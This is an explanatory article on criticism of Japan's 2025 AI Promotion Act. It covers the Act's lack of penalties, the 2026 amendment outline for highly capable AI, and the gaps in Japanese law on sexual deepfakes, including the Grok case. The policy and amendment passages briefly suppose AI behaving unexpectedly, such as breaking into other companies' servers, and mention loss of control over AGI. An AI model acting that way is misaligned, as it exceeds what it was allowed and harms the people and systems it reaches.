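# Criticism of Japan's AI Promotion Act: penalties, deepfakes and copyright

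## What the Act says and how it passed

Japan's AI Promotion Act is the country's first law devoted to artificial intelligence. The Diet, Japan's parliament, enacted it on 28 May 2025, when Shigeru Ishiba was prime minister. Formally, it is Act No. 53 of 2025, a law to promote the research, development and use of AI-related technology. Its 28 articles deal mainly with research, shared facilities, skills, a national AI plan and the body that runs it, and they contain no penalties.

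Critics argue that the state cannot make companies comply with the Act because it has no penalties. They also argue that it does little for victims of sexual deepfakes, which are sexual images or videos of a real person made or altered with AI without that person's consent. Writers, artists and performers add that it leaves in place copyright rules that let developers train AI on their work without asking. The government has given all of them much the same answer, that existing laws and guidelines already cover these harms. Because the Act itself obliges companies to do very little, protection depends largely on those laws and guidelines.

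### Duties and powers in the text

Japanese Law Translation publishes the official bilingual text, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律* (2025). Most of the Act's duties fall on the state. Under Article 4, the national government must draw up and carry out measures to promote AI, and must promote its use in government offices. A headquarters under the Cabinet, chaired by the prime minister and including every other minister, prepares a basic plan for the Cabinet to adopt. Local governments, universities and research institutes also have duties, though several only require them to "endeavor".

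Article 7, the main provision for companies, covers anyone who intends to develop or provide AI products or services, or to use AI in business. A bank with a chatbot therefore falls under it, as does the developer of the underlying model. These businesses are to endeavour to become more efficient and create new industries through active use of AI. They also "must cooperate" with national and local government measures, which is firmer than Article 8's requirement that citizens endeavour to cooperate. But no article defines cooperation or attaches a consequence to refusing it.

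Two other articles indicate what businesses might have to cooperate with. Under Article 13, the government prepares guidelines in line with international norms. Under Article 16, it studies AI trends and cases of harm, then gives guidance, advice or information, or takes "other necessary measures", which the government says include publishing the name of an offending business. Such guidelines and requests are soft law, so a company that ignores them faces no legal sanction.

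Article 3(4) of the Act acknowledges that wrongful or inappropriate development and use of AI may facilitate "use for crimes, leak of personal information, copyright infringement" and other damage to citizens' lives and rights. The same paragraph calls for measures to ensure transparency in AI development and use, but it does not require any company to disclose information.

In *AI新法を読み解く*, a law-firm newsletter, 福岡 (2025) compared the bill to Japan's "basic laws" on subjects such as education and disaster response, which set out national policy and leave detailed rules to other statutes. The writer, Shinnosuke Fukuoka, had sat on the government study group that did the preparatory work for the bill. He saw the absence of penalties as natural, because AI in medicine belongs under the law on medical products and AI in cars under the law on road vehicles, and one statute for every field would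 fit none of them well. He therefore rejected the criticism that a law without penalties must be ineffective. His defence works only where another law covers the problem, however, and he conceded that some of the sectoral laws had not caught up with AI.

Article 2 of the Act's Supplementary Provisions requires the government to review how the Act is working in light of international trends and social and economic change, and to act on the results if it finds that necessary. The article sets no deadline, unlike Japan's personal information law, which 福岡 cited for comparison and which must be reviewed every three years. Even so, a government panel outlined an amendment in November 2026 that would introduce penalties for a narrow class of risks.

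### Why the government chose this form

AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会's *中間とりまとめ* (2025) explains the reasoning behind the Act. The government's AI Strategy Council and its study group on AI rules issued this interim report on 4 February 2025. Until then, Japan had dealt with AI through guidelines and general law, while the European Union had adopted an AI Act that bans some uses and puts heavy duties on others.

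The Council and the study group weighed statutes against soft law. They wrote that penalties let public bodies compel compliance but may hold back the regulated field, and that the scope of a penal rule takes time to settle because it has to be clear. Guidelines can change quickly and do less damage to innovation, but they rely on companies' goodwill. Article 7 is based on the two bodies' view that a statute without penalties, as a middle course, can still exert some discipline on companies at home and abroad by putting their responsibilities in writing.

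From this they concluded that ministries should first use existing laws where these cover a field, then guidelines, and should confine new statutory rules to problems that companies cannot be expected to solve voluntarily. A chart in the interim report matches each type of AI risk with the laws that apply to it. For example, it lists the Penal Code and the child pornography law, among others, for deepfakes, and the Copyright Act for infringement in training and output. The only risk listed without an applicable law is that humans lose control of artificial general intelligence.

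The Council and the study group wanted the government to investigate serious incidents and keep track of what companies were doing. They thought this was impossible without companies' cooperation, so they wanted a law that gave the government a basis for requesting it.

The two bodies wrote that Japanese companies are generally conscientious about the law, so new rules might make them hesitate more than necessary over research and new services. One premise of this argument is weak, because the two bodies also observed that foreign companies supply much of the generative AI (AI that produces text, images or sound) used in Japan. They recommended considering rules that would expressly cover those companies. The Act has no provision expressly covering them; Article 7 applies to any person who fits its description.

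In its summary of the bill, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（AI法案）概要*, the Cabinet Office justified the legislation with figures on public anxiety and Japan's slow uptake of AI. The first two rows below come from a 2023 survey by the accounting firm KPMG, and the other two come from a survey by Japan's communications ministry.

| | Japan | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think AI needs regulation | 77% | 67% | 65% | 56% |
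| Think current rules make AI safe to use | 13% | 30% | 39% | 74% |
| Individuals who use generative AI | 9% | 46% | 35% | 56% |
| Companies that use generative AI at work | 47% | 85% | 73% | 84% |

Private investment in AI in Japan was about $0.7 billion in 2023, the twelfth highest in the world, compared with $67.2 billion in the United States. The Cabinet Office concluded that Japan needed a law that would both promote innovation and address risk.

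Japan's 77% was near the middle of the 17 countries in the KPMG survey, but the 13% who trusted the existing rules was the lowest share of all. The law that followed nevertheless reflected the government's plan to rely on those rules first.

### What the public asked for

The government consulted on a draft of the interim report from 27 December 2024 to 23 January 2025. It received 4,557 comments, according to the official summary of responses, AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会's *「中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見募集結果* (2025). 1,868 individuals sent 4,217 of the comments, and 38 companies and associations sent the other 340. Individuals commented most often on the balance between statutes and soft law (975 comments).

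Many of them wanted the opposite of what the draft proposed, arguing that existing laws and guidelines were not enough and that Japan needed regulation with penalties. They asked for compulsory disclosure of training data because, they said, developers were using works without permission and AI systems were producing imitations. Against deepfakes they wanted rules such as mandatory digital watermarks, which mark content as AI-made. They also asked for the owners of works used in training data to be included in the panels and hearings. The study group had indeed heard no organisation of creators, though it heard 15 researchers, companies and other bodies, including Google, Microsoft and Meta.

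Companies and associations worried more about the burden of investigations and certification, and asked for clear definitions and consistency with foreign rules. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business lobby, opposed penalties, arguing that they would slow innovation and that duties alone would be effective enough. But SoftBank warned that foreign companies might weigh a penalty against the profit and move into legal grey areas, and asked for the same rules for domestic and foreign firms. JEITA, the electronics industry association, objected to the premise about law-abiding Japanese companies because most generative AI in Japan came from abroad.

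In response to the calls for penalties, the secretariat added a passage on what future guidelines might cover, including steps by developers to reduce inappropriate output and support for suitable transparency about training data. It also added examples of crimes involving AI that existing law had covered. It pointed to a sentence already in the draft, under which the government should consider whether rules are necessary for AI that seriously threatens basic rights. It gave many other comments a stock reply that officials would take them into account in later policy work.

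The 1,868 people who answered the consultation chose to take part, so they are not a representative sample of the country, but their demands are broadly consistent with the KPMG figures. Their responses also show that the government had received the main complaints about the Act, on penalties, deepfakes and training data, before the Cabinet approved a bill.

### From bill to law

The Cabinet approved the bill on 28 February 2025 and sent it to the Diet the same day. Ishiba's coalition of the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) and Komeito had no majority in the lower house, the House of Representatives, so it needed opposition votes. According to Japan Press Weekly's *JCP Shiokawa calls for banning military use of AI* (2025), the Constitutional Democratic Party, the largest opposition party, and Nippon Ishin no Kai (the Japan Innovation Party) voted with the coalition in the lower house's Cabinet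 Committee. The Japanese Communist Party and Reiwa Shinsengumi, a small left-wing party, voted against. Japan Press Weekly, which carries Communist Party news in English, dates the vote to 18 April, but the committee's own resolution on the bill is dated 24 April.

In the debate before the vote, the Communist speaker, Tetsuya Shiokawa, called for a ban on military uses of AI. This suggests that the party opposed the bill at least partly over that issue, which was quite different from the demands in the consultation.

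The upper house, the House of Councillors, passed the bill on 28 May. The Japan News' *Japan's House of Councillors passes AI promotion bill* (2025) lists five parties in favour: the four that had backed it in committee and the Democratic Party for the People. According to Jiji Press' *Japan enacts bill on AI development, risks* (2025), the bill left out penalties to avoid discouraging technological development, and the Penal Code and copyright law would apply instead.

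The Cabinet Committees of both houses attached supplementary resolutions, which are non-binding lists of requests to the government that Diet committees adopt alongside a bill. A resolution does not change the bill's text, but it records what the committee expects and lets a party that wanted more from the bill vote for it while still registering that demand. The lower house committee's list, 衆議院内閣委員会's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案に対する附帯決議* (2025), covers both promoting AI and limiting its harms. The committee asked the government to give full weight to the benefits of AI adoption as well as to minimising risk. It also requested public education about AI's risks, domestically built Japanese-language AI services and stronger action on deepfake pornography.

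Ishiba met the AI Strategy Council on 2 June. AI戦略会議's *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025), the minutes of the meeting, records that the minister in charge, Minoru Kiuchi, listed deepfakes and discrimination among the main issues of the Diet debate. He did not list copyright, although it had been one of the main subjects of individuals' comments. The interim report had left copyright to other parts of government, and Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, the rule that mattered most to creators, was unchanged. One Council member acknowledged the criticism that the new law was weak on enforcement and suggested presenting this as a strength. The member argued that officials who can impose penalties often hold back in unclear cases, whereas under a law without penalties both officials and companies could raise problems early. Ishiba told the Council that how the government operated the law would now be extremely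 important.

According to 内閣府's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）*, the Cabinet Office's page on the law, the Act took partial effect on 4 June 2025 and full effect on 1 September, when the provisions on the headquarters and the basic plan came into force. Ishiba left office on 21 October 2025, less than two months after the Act took full effect, and Sanae Takaichi, also of the LDP, succeeded him. By April 2026 the Cabinet had adopted the basic plan. In *日本初の「AI 法」が成立*, a law-firm briefing from that month, 矢倉, アルバグリ and colleagues (2026) still saw no major departure in the Act from the earlier soft-law policy.

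## No penalties: guidance, naming and the dispute over enforcement

The Act's effect on companies depends largely on Article 16, which sets out what the state can do when AI causes harm. Under it, officials rely on companies to answer their questions and follow their advice. Critics doubted from the start that every company would, and in November 2026 a government working group recorded that some had not cooperated.

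### How Article 16 works

Article 16 requires the state to analyse cases in which someone has infringed citizens' rights or interests by developing or using AI for a wrongful purpose or in an inappropriate way. If fraudsters used a company's AI service to imitate a celebrity's face and voice and sell fake investments, officials would look into the case and question the company. Article 7 requires the company to cooperate, but no article lets officials compel an answer, demand documents or inspect premises.

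Based on their findings, officials might advise the company to block imitations of real people. If it refused, they could not order it to change the service or fine it. The police could still pursue the fraudsters, but prosecuting them would not oblige the company to change anything.

Article 16 may also apply too late to prevent harm. Members of the working group that began reviewing the Act in October 2026 said its provisions on harm assume that an infringement has already happened, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). They questioned whether officials could use the article to request reports when harm was only likely. The state can study general trends in AI before harm occurs, but that is quite different from questioning a developer about a dangerous fault in a particular model.

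The government's answer to the problem of refusal was that it could publish the name of a business involved in serious AI harm. It relies on the words "other necessary measures", which are broad enough to include this. But they do not specify how serious the harm must be, or whether the business may respond before officials publish its name, so a company deciding whether to refuse has little basis for judging the risk.

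Naming puts pressure on a business because it can lose customers, partners and public contracts as a result. It is therefore likely to matter most to Japanese companies that sell to other Japanese companies or to the state, and the government already considered such companies conscientious about the law. A foreign developer with most of its customers elsewhere has less to lose, and an anonymous developer can't be named. Members of the working group raised a related difficulty with open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) whose developers are unknown.

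### The Yomiuri's objection and the government's replies

The Yomiuri Shimbun, one of Japan's largest newspapers, criticised the bill in an editorial eleven days after the Cabinet approved it. The English version, The Japan News' *AI Bill* (2025), calls the planned regulation insufficient and asks whether developers would follow the government's guidance without enforceable measures. Some LDP members wanted penalties for unscrupulous developers, but the government had decided against including any. The newspaper urged the parties to consider revising the bill to make it more effective.

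The editorial's examples support the case for action better than they support penalties on developers. In one, fraudsters used celebrities' faces and voices in a wave of social media videos to promote investments. In another, opponents of nuclear power were believed to have used AI to write about 4,000 of the roughly 40,000 submissions to the public consultation on Japan's energy plan. The main wrongdoers in both cases were users, and a penalty on the developer would not reach them. Such a penalty could make the developer add safeguards, but the editorial does not explain which safeguards would stop someone from generating ordinary political comments in bulk. The editorial also blames these problems mainly on the 2018 change to copyright law, which has little to do with fraud or mass commenting.

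The government mainly replied that penalties might discourage development. Its advisers, AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会, had recommended in a summary of their interim report that it continue to consider rules for future risks once the first measures were in place. The AI Strategy Council member's argument that officials can raise problems sooner without penalties is plausible for a company willing to talk to them, but early advice does not help much if the company ignores it.

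The government also relied on guidelines to fill in what the Act leaves out. The AI headquarters adopted guidelines under Article 13 on 19 December 2025. According to White & Case's *Japan’s first AI legislation becomes law*, these recommend that everyone covered by the Act match precautions to risk, involve the people affected, manage risks from development to use, and respond quickly as risks change. They also recommend more specific practices for government, businesses and the public. The separate AI Guidelines for Business reached version 1.2 on 31 March 2026.

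In its newsletter *日本のAI法制* (2026), One Asia Lawyers Group warns companies not to assume that they need do nothing because there is no binding law, arguing that the two sets of guidelines shape what is expected of them in practice. This is some evidence that soft law influences careful businesses, though companies that read a law firm's compliance newsletter are probably not the ones the Act's critics worried about.

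### Japan compared with other countries

Japan's reliance on soft law is not unusual. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) studied places that host no developer of the most advanced models but still have to deal with those models' effects. They looked for provisions on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting certain conduct and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions on at least three of these subjects, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the European Union, none of the twenty legally required developers to have their models evaluated.

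Schwab and colleagues also found that prohibitions dealt with what people do with an AI system nearly four times as often as with what the system can do. Enforcement therefore tends to come only after harm has happened, as it does under Article 16. These figures suggest that Japan's form of law is not unusual, but they do not show that it works, because the study counted what governments had written and did not measure how companies responded.

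The study's literature review contains two opposing arguments about how foreign developers might respond. The first is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the accompanying documents, such as risk assessments and disclosures. Preparing two sets of documents is cheap compared with building the model, so the developer can give European customers everything EU law requires and give others much less. If so, a Japanese transparency guideline has little influence on a company that can decline to follow it without consequence.

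The opposing argument concerns safety measures built into the model itself. Making a different model for each market would be expensive, so companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI may apply its measures worldwide. Japan would then benefit from stricter rules elsewhere without having to enforce its own. Both arguments could be right. Japanese users would then get many of the same safeguards as Europeans, but the Japanese government would still struggle to find out how those safeguards worked or why they had failed, which is information that Article 16 inquiries are also meant to obtain.

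### Businesses that did not cooperate

The strongest evidence on this point is a draft outline from the government's own review, dated 18 November 2026. In it, the working group wrote that the state had made inquiries under Article 16 and that some businesses had not cooperated. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026) reports that the group did not identify the businesses or the inquiries.

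Without those details, it is impossible to tell how common refusal was or whether the businesses were foreign. The evidence is a single sentence in a draft, but it shows that some businesses did not cooperate as Article 7 requires, which the Yomiuri had predicted. The group also did not name the businesses. The government had proposed naming for cases of serious harm, which is different from failing to answer an inquiry, so this was not necessarily a failure to use the measure. But it suggests that naming does little to help officials while they are still trying to establish whether serious harm has occurred.

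The published summary of the group's first meeting, on 28 October, does not attribute remarks to individuals. It records the view that voluntary information-gathering worked in some places but not in others, and that binding law might now be necessary for certain disclosures. One member also pointed out that the existing laws on which the government relied left a gap, because laws for particular industries apply close to the point of use and do not regulate the development and testing of models.

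### The change of course

The ruling LDP had reached a similar conclusion in April 2026, when its panel on AI and Web3 asked the government to study penalties for businesses that ignored requests for reports or information. According to Asia Today's *Japan ruling party seeks AI penalties over deepfakes, piracy* (2026), the panel argued that without penalties the government could not make uncooperative operators respond. It also wanted operators to explain how they handled training data, how they guarded against unauthorised imitations of anime and manga characters, and what they had done to correct failures. Much of the pressure for penalties at this stage therefore came from concerns about deepfakes and copyright.

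On 14 July the Cabinet adopted a second basic plan for AI. According to One Asia Lawyers Group, it promised to review AI rules, including the Act, actively and constantly. On 22 October Minoru Kihara, the chief cabinet secretary, asked the minister in charge of AI, Toshiharu Furukawa, to proceed with reviewing the Act and related laws and to strengthen the AI Safety Institute, which evaluates the safety of AI models. Most of Kihara's instructions, recorded in 首相官邸's *ＡＩ・デジタル改革推進会議* (2026), concerned faster adoption of AI in government, industry and daily life.

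The working group first met six days later. Its seven members were three professors, two lawyers, the head of the AI company ABEJA and a representative of Keidanren, Japan's main business federation. The Cabinet Office said it had set up the group because of growing concern that highly capable AI could put people's lives in serious danger if it were misused or behaved unexpectedly. This concern differed from the one that had motivated the LDP panel in April, and it shaped the result.

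Several members urged restraint, arguing that AI law should not cover every risk and that companies would become overcautious if they could not tell whether a rule applied to them. Some worried that Japanese companies would bear most of the burden if the state could not enforce the rules abroad. Others raised the possibility of emergency orders and direct punishment for cases that threatened public safety.

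On 11 November the group heard from six companies: NTT, Sakana AI, SB Intuitions, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The submissions of Sakana AI and OpenAI were not public, but three of the others show where companies disagreed:

- Anthropic called voluntary efforts by developers insufficient and supported clear rules and government oversight, confined to developers of the most advanced models. It wanted other countries to accept the same evaluation and the same report.
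- Google warned against a rigid approach and opposed duties that apply before a service is released. It wanted any incident reports limited to cases such as those in which serious damage had actually occurred in Japan.
- SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, asked for protection of trade secrets and for rules that worked equally well on services supplied from abroad.

Anthropic's position weakens the argument that any binding duty would drive developers away, at least for the largest developers. However, those companies already face duties in California and the European Union, so a similar Japanese rule would burden them less than it would a smaller company not already subject to such duties.

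### The November 2026 amendment outline

The government's AI strategy panel outlined the amending bill on 27 November, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). The government planned to complete the bill soon and submit it to the Diet. The table compares the Act with the scheme described in the working group's papers and that week's reports.

| | Act in force | Amendment outline |
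|---|---|---|
| Businesses covered | Anyone who develops or provides AI products or services, or uses AI in business | Providers of highly capable AI services with a certain level of use in Japan |
| When the state can seek information about harm | After an infringement | When serious harm has occurred or may occur |
| If a business does not answer | No sanction | Penalty |
| If its safeguards are inadequate | Guidance or advice | Recommendation, then an order |
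| If it still does not act | Naming, on the government's reading | Penalty for disobeying the order |

The working group called these penalties indirect. A provider would have a legal duty to take safety measures, but the state would not punish it simply for neglecting them or for the harm that followed. The state would first recommend improvements, then issue an order if the provider ignored the recommendation, and penalize the provider only if it disobeyed the order. It could also penalize a provider for failing to make a required report.

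This design partly answers the old objection that the scope of a penal rule takes time to settle. Under the outline, officials would tell a company what was wrong before it risked punishment, so the statute would not need to describe every unsafe practice in advance. But enforcement would be slower, and a company could release a dangerous service, wait for a recommendation and an order, and comply at the last moment without incurring a penalty under the Act.

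The working group limited the new duties to dangers that had become more prominent since the Act passed. These are the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and unexpected behaviour by AI that seriously disrupts society. According to a Kyodo report relayed in IT之家's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), providers would, for example, have to make their models refuse questions about how to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and prevent AI from unexpectedly breaking into other companies' servers.

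People and companies that only use AI would face no penalties. The group was also reluctant to put the full duties on a business that builds another company's model into its own product, since the original provider is better placed to make the model safe. It considered exempting specialised services that pose little risk. Foreign services would be covered if enough people in Japan used them, which meets the demand for equal treatment that SoftBank and others made in the 2025 consultation. The draft of 18 November still left the performance threshold undecided. Enforcing an order against a company with no staff or assets in Japan also remained difficult.

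The size of the penalties is also uncertain, since the draft gave no types or maximum amounts. Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, an article on the technology site Paktechstan, reports that businesses that disobey orders would face fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) and individuals up to a year in prison. He also describes on-site inspections, penalties for false reports and an express power to name companies that defy recommendations or orders. The Jiji report and the relayed Kyodo report do not give these figures, so they should be treated as unconfirmed.

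If the figure of 100 million yen for fines is right, it is low by foreign standards. The working group's comparison listed maximum penalties of $1 million in California and, in the European Union, 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros. A fine of 100 million yen would be small for a large developer, so SoftBank's worry about companies weighing penalties against profit would still apply. A prison term might deter such a company more if Japan could enforce it, as might an express power to name offenders if customers cared about that.

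The outline leaves the rest of the 2025 approach in place. The working group wrote that it would not be appropriate to regulate AI development and use as such, or to deal with all AI risks in one general law. Existing laws and guidelines would continue to cover everything outside the new duties. An operator that refused to answer questions about deepfakes or copied characters, two of the LDP panel's main concerns in April, would still face only guidance, advice and possible naming, unless another law applied.

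## Sexual deepfakes: what existing law covers and what it misses

The government relied mainly on the Penal Code, the child pornography law, a 2014 law on intimate images and takedown rules for online platforms to deal with sexual deepfakes. On 27 May 2025, the day before the Act passed, Toshiko Takeya, an upper house member from Komeito, questioned whether these laws were enough. She asked the minister in charge, Minoru Kiuchi, whether the bill would help prevent people from possessing AI-made child pornography or passing on AI-made intimate images.

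Kiuchi answered that existing criminal law applied first, according to the Diet record quoted in 国会まるごとナビ's *性的ディープフェイクへAI法でどう対応するか*. He said the state would investigate under Article 16 where that law was hard to apply and people's rights were at risk. He did not say how soon a victim could expect an image to be removed, or what findings would lead the government to propose a new law.

### What each law punishes

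These laws mostly punish people for distributing images. None of them makes it a crime simply to create a sexual deepfake of an adult.

Under Article 175 of the Penal Code, anyone who distributes obscene material to the public or to many people faces up to two years in prison. The article protects public morals, not the person depicted, so the police can act without a complaint from the victim. In practice, obscenity in Japan depends largely on whether genitals are visible, which is why Japanese studios blur them. A deepfake made from a blurred commercial film may therefore not be legally obscene, however humiliating it is.

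Defamation under Article 230 means publicly stating facts that damage someone's reputation, whether or not the facts are true, and it carries up to three years in prison. Prosecutors can argue that a realistic deepfake is a false statement that the person appeared in pornography. The argument is weaker if the post labels the image as fake, though the lesser offence of insult might still apply. For either offence, the victim has to file a criminal complaint, normally within six months of learning who was responsible.

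The child pornography law covers sexual images of a real person under 18, but not images of an entirely invented child. It punishes supplying such images, making them in order to supply them, and possessing them for one's own sexual interest. It is less clear whether the body must also be real. In 2020 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had made computer graphics from photographs of a real naked child, so an image redrawn from a photograph can still be illegal. But in a typical school deepfake, only the face is the child's and the AI has invented the rest. Prosecutors could argue that the image as a whole depicts that child naked, and the defence could reply that it shows nobody's actual body.

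The 2014 law on intimate images, a response to "revenge porn", sets a penalty of up to three years in prison for publishing a private sexual image in a way that lets others identify the person. Prosecution again requires a complaint from the victim. But the law covers only images made by photographing the victim naked or in a sexual act. On the usual reading, this excludes a face placed on another body, although the government counted the law among its answers to deepfakes.

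The Information Distribution Platform Act, in force since April 2025, sets the takedown rules. Large platforms designated by the government must accept removal requests from people whose rights a post infringes, and must normally reply within seven days. The government can order a platform to follow this procedure and fine it if it disobeys, but the platform decides whether to remove the post.

| Law | What it covers | Must the victim act? | Making an image and keeping it |
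|---|---|---|---|
| Penal Code, obscenity | Distribution to the public or to many people | No | Not covered |
| Penal Code, defamation | Public statements that damage reputation | Yes, by criminal complaint | Not covered |
| Child pornography law | Supply, making for supply, possession | No | Possession covered, if the image counts as showing a real child |
| Intimate images law | Publication of images photographed of the victim | Yes, by criminal complaint | Not covered |
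| Platform Act | How large platforms handle removal requests | Yes, by request to the platform | Not covered |

No law in the table specifically prohibits offering a tool that makes these images. ENCOUNT's *「好きな子をAVに」 写真1枚で性的動画をAI生成…無料サービスが拡散 「現状取り締まる法律がない」弁護士が見解* (August 2026) examined a service that puts a face from one photograph onto a performer in a pornographic video. The operator advertised it as legal and claimed more than 300,000 users. Kazuma Higuchi, a lawyer, told the outlet that no current law allowed the authorities to stop it. According to 秋山's *「好きな子をAV女優に」30万人が使った生成AIサービスから、エロと技術と、最後は愛の話まで* (2026), Higuchi thought that using the service was probably legal as long as the user kept the result private. The service's domain was registered in September 2023, nearly three years before its advertisements caused an outcry.

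The operator could be guilty of helping users commit a crime, but only if the users commit one, so helping an adult make a legal video is not an offence. If users publish the videos, prosecutors would have to show that the operator knew and accepted that this would happen. The Supreme Court set a demanding standard for this in 2011, when it acquitted the developer of Winny, a file-sharing program that many people used for piracy. An advertisement inviting users to put someone they like into pornography shows that the operator expected them to make deepfakes, but it is weaker evidence that the operator expected them to publish the results.

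### Three invented cases

Suppose a man puts an actress's face on a performer in a pornographic film and posts the video publicly. The police can use the obscenity law if the film is uncensored, or defamation law if the actress complains, and the studio may have a copyright claim. The actress can also ask the platform to remove the video. In 2020 police arrested two men over celebrity deepfakes on suspicion of defamation and copyright infringement. Existing law is therefore fairly strong in such cases, provided that the police can identify and reach the man.

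Existing law is much weaker if a pupil uses an app to make a classmate appear naked in a school photograph, then keeps the image on a phone. The pupil has distributed nothing, so the obscenity, defamation and intimate images laws do not apply. The pupil might still be guilty of possessing child pornography, but it is unsettled whether that offence covers an image in which the body is invented. A pupil under 14 is also too young for criminal punishment, and the victim may never learn that the image exists.

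In the third case, an office worker makes a fake nude image of an adult colleague and shares it with five friends in a closed chat. Five people may be too few for this to count as distribution under the obscenity law. It could be defamation, because courts have accepted that telling a few people can count as public if they are likely to spread the story, but the colleague would have to find out and complain. She could also sue for damages, but only if she knew about the image. The takedown rules apply to posts meant for the public, so they generally do not cover private chats.

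The Act changes little for any of these victims, because Article 16 gives officials no power to punish the person who made the image or to order anyone to delete it.

### What the government learned about the tools

The Act's clearest contribution has been information about sexual deepfakes. Officials began studying them before the AI headquarters was in place, and the Cabinet Office published the findings in *ＡＩ法に基づく調査研究等について*. Officials tested about 50 web apps reported to produce sexual deepfakes and found that only a few still could. Cloud companies had suspended the other apps or told their operators to disable the function because the apps broke the companies' terms of service.

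This gives some support to voluntary action, since most of the web apps had been closed through private contracts, without a new law. But officials also found at least 10,000 image and video generators that people can download to their own computers, where a cloud company can't switch them off. They confirmed that some of these can make sexual deepfakes. The generators take more effort to install, but guides were in circulation, and officials judged that secondary school pupils could use them easily.

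A non-profit organisation that supports victims of digital sexual abuse told officials that the targets of sexual deepfakes had shifted from celebrities to ordinary people. The cases it knew of were increasing, and a rise in March and April suggested that people were misusing graduation albums. Most images spread in closed online communities, and officials acknowledged that they probably could not see the full extent of the problem. The Cabinet Office promised to keep studying it and to consider what measures were needed.

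### Cases involving minors

The National Police Agency first published figures on sexual deepfakes of under-18s in December 2025. Police had dealt with 79 cases between January and September of that year, and pupils at the victim's own school were involved in more than half, according to Jiji Press' *Over Half of Deepfakes with Under-18 Victims Made by Classmates* (2025). The latest figures, in Jiji Press' *Child Sexual Deepfakes More than Double in Japan in 1st Half* (2026), are considerably higher:

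| | Cases |
|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | 60 |
| All of 2025 | 114 |
| January to June 2026 | 123 |

Of the victims in the first half of 2026, 79 were in junior high school, 38 in high school and three in elementary school. The agency could not establish the background of the other three. In 83 cases the suspects were pupils at the victim's school, and in seven they were people the victim had met online. 秋山 adds that four cases involved strangers who had secretly photographed the victim, for example in the street.

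As 秋山 points out, these are cases police handled after reports and requests for help, not arrests. Some of the increase may therefore reflect greater awareness among schools and parents. The figures also leave out adults and any child who does not know about the image or does not report it. The agency warned in a February 2026 release that hidden cases were likely.

Suspects are mostly schoolmates of the victims, which weakens the case for relying on criminal law alone. Many are children, some too young to punish, and prosecution comes after the image has spread. A rule aimed at app providers could prevent harm that the threat of prison would not, at least where the provider can be identified.

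Police do act when images are shared widely. In August 2026, Tokyo police arrested a 32-year-old office worker on suspicion of using AI to turn photographs of a 12-year-old girl into nude images. He had allegedly shared them in an online community open to more than 1,000 people, according to Japan Today's *Man arrested for using AI to create nude images*. News On Japan's *Man Arrested for Allegedly Posting AI-Generated Obscene Images* reported that he admitted the allegations, and that police had also referred an 18-year-old high school pupil to prosecutors.

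### What the Diet committees asked for

Both Cabinet Committees had addressed deepfake pornography, especially of children, in their supplementary resolutions. The lower house committee asked the government to enforce existing laws strictly, protect victims and press site operators harder to delete illegal images. It also asked the government to study how to make these measures more effective and to act on the results. The upper house committee added requests for education to prevent the harm and for steps to make it easier for victims to file criminal complaints.

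Prosecution for defamation or under the intimate images law requires a complaint from the victim, who may have to describe the image repeatedly to officials. Easing that burden would help the actress in the invented case but not the pupil, because neither law covers an image that nobody has shared.

Education was the easiest request for the government to meet. The police agency produced warning material for children, and Kumamoto Prefecture's police and education authorities asked schools to use it in a January 2026 notice. The notice described pupils altering photographs from school events and graduation albums, then sharing them with friends or on social media. The police agency also planned to raise the subject in its lectures on delinquency.

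Neither committee asked the government to make creating a sexual deepfake a crime. Tottori Prefecture went further in 2025, amending its youth protection ordinance to ban making AI sexual images from pictures of real children and adding an administrative fine of up to 50,000 yen. A prefecture can do little about app providers abroad, but the ordinance covers private images that national law may miss.

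Other countries have made creation a crime nationally. In *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, Bailie (2026) found that a smaller but growing number of jurisdictions punish creation as well as distribution. In England and Wales, it is now an offence to intentionally create an intimate image of another person without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. South Korea punishes creation with up to seven years in prison, and possessing or watching such images with up to three. Under either law, the office worker in the invented case would probably have committed an offence before he opened the chat.

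The police would have to search private devices to prove an offence of this kind, and in Japan many of the suspects would be schoolchildren. But prosecutors would not have to show that an image was obscene, that it damaged a reputation or that enough people saw it.

Some government advisers wanted a stronger Act as well. At an April 2026 meeting of the government's expert panel on AI strategy, Naoto Ikegai, a law professor at Hitotsubashi University, described Article 16 as a framework for collecting information voluntarily. He said the challenge was to make its guidance and advice more effective, and called for more staff at the AI Safety Institute to help with worsening problems such as deepfakes.

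### Grok

By then the government had already faced a much larger case. In January 2026, users of X, Elon Musk's social media platform, were posting large numbers of sexualised images of real people. They made the images with Grok, an AI tool on the platform that alters photographs in response to typed requests.

On 16 January Kimi Onoda, then minister for AI strategy, announced that the Cabinet Office had asked X to take measures against these images and to report how it planned to deal with the problem. If nothing improved, the government might issue guidance based on the AI law, according to a Kyodo story in Bernama, *Japan calls on X to take measures against AI-generated sexualised images* (2026). Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026) reported that X had not replied by then and that Onoda said the government would examine every option, including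 legal measures.

The legal basis of the request is uncertain. The Cabinet Office, which is responsible for the Act, could have relied on Article 16 to question X, but Kyodo presented guidance under the law as a possible next step. Either way, the Act sets no penalty for ignoring the request.

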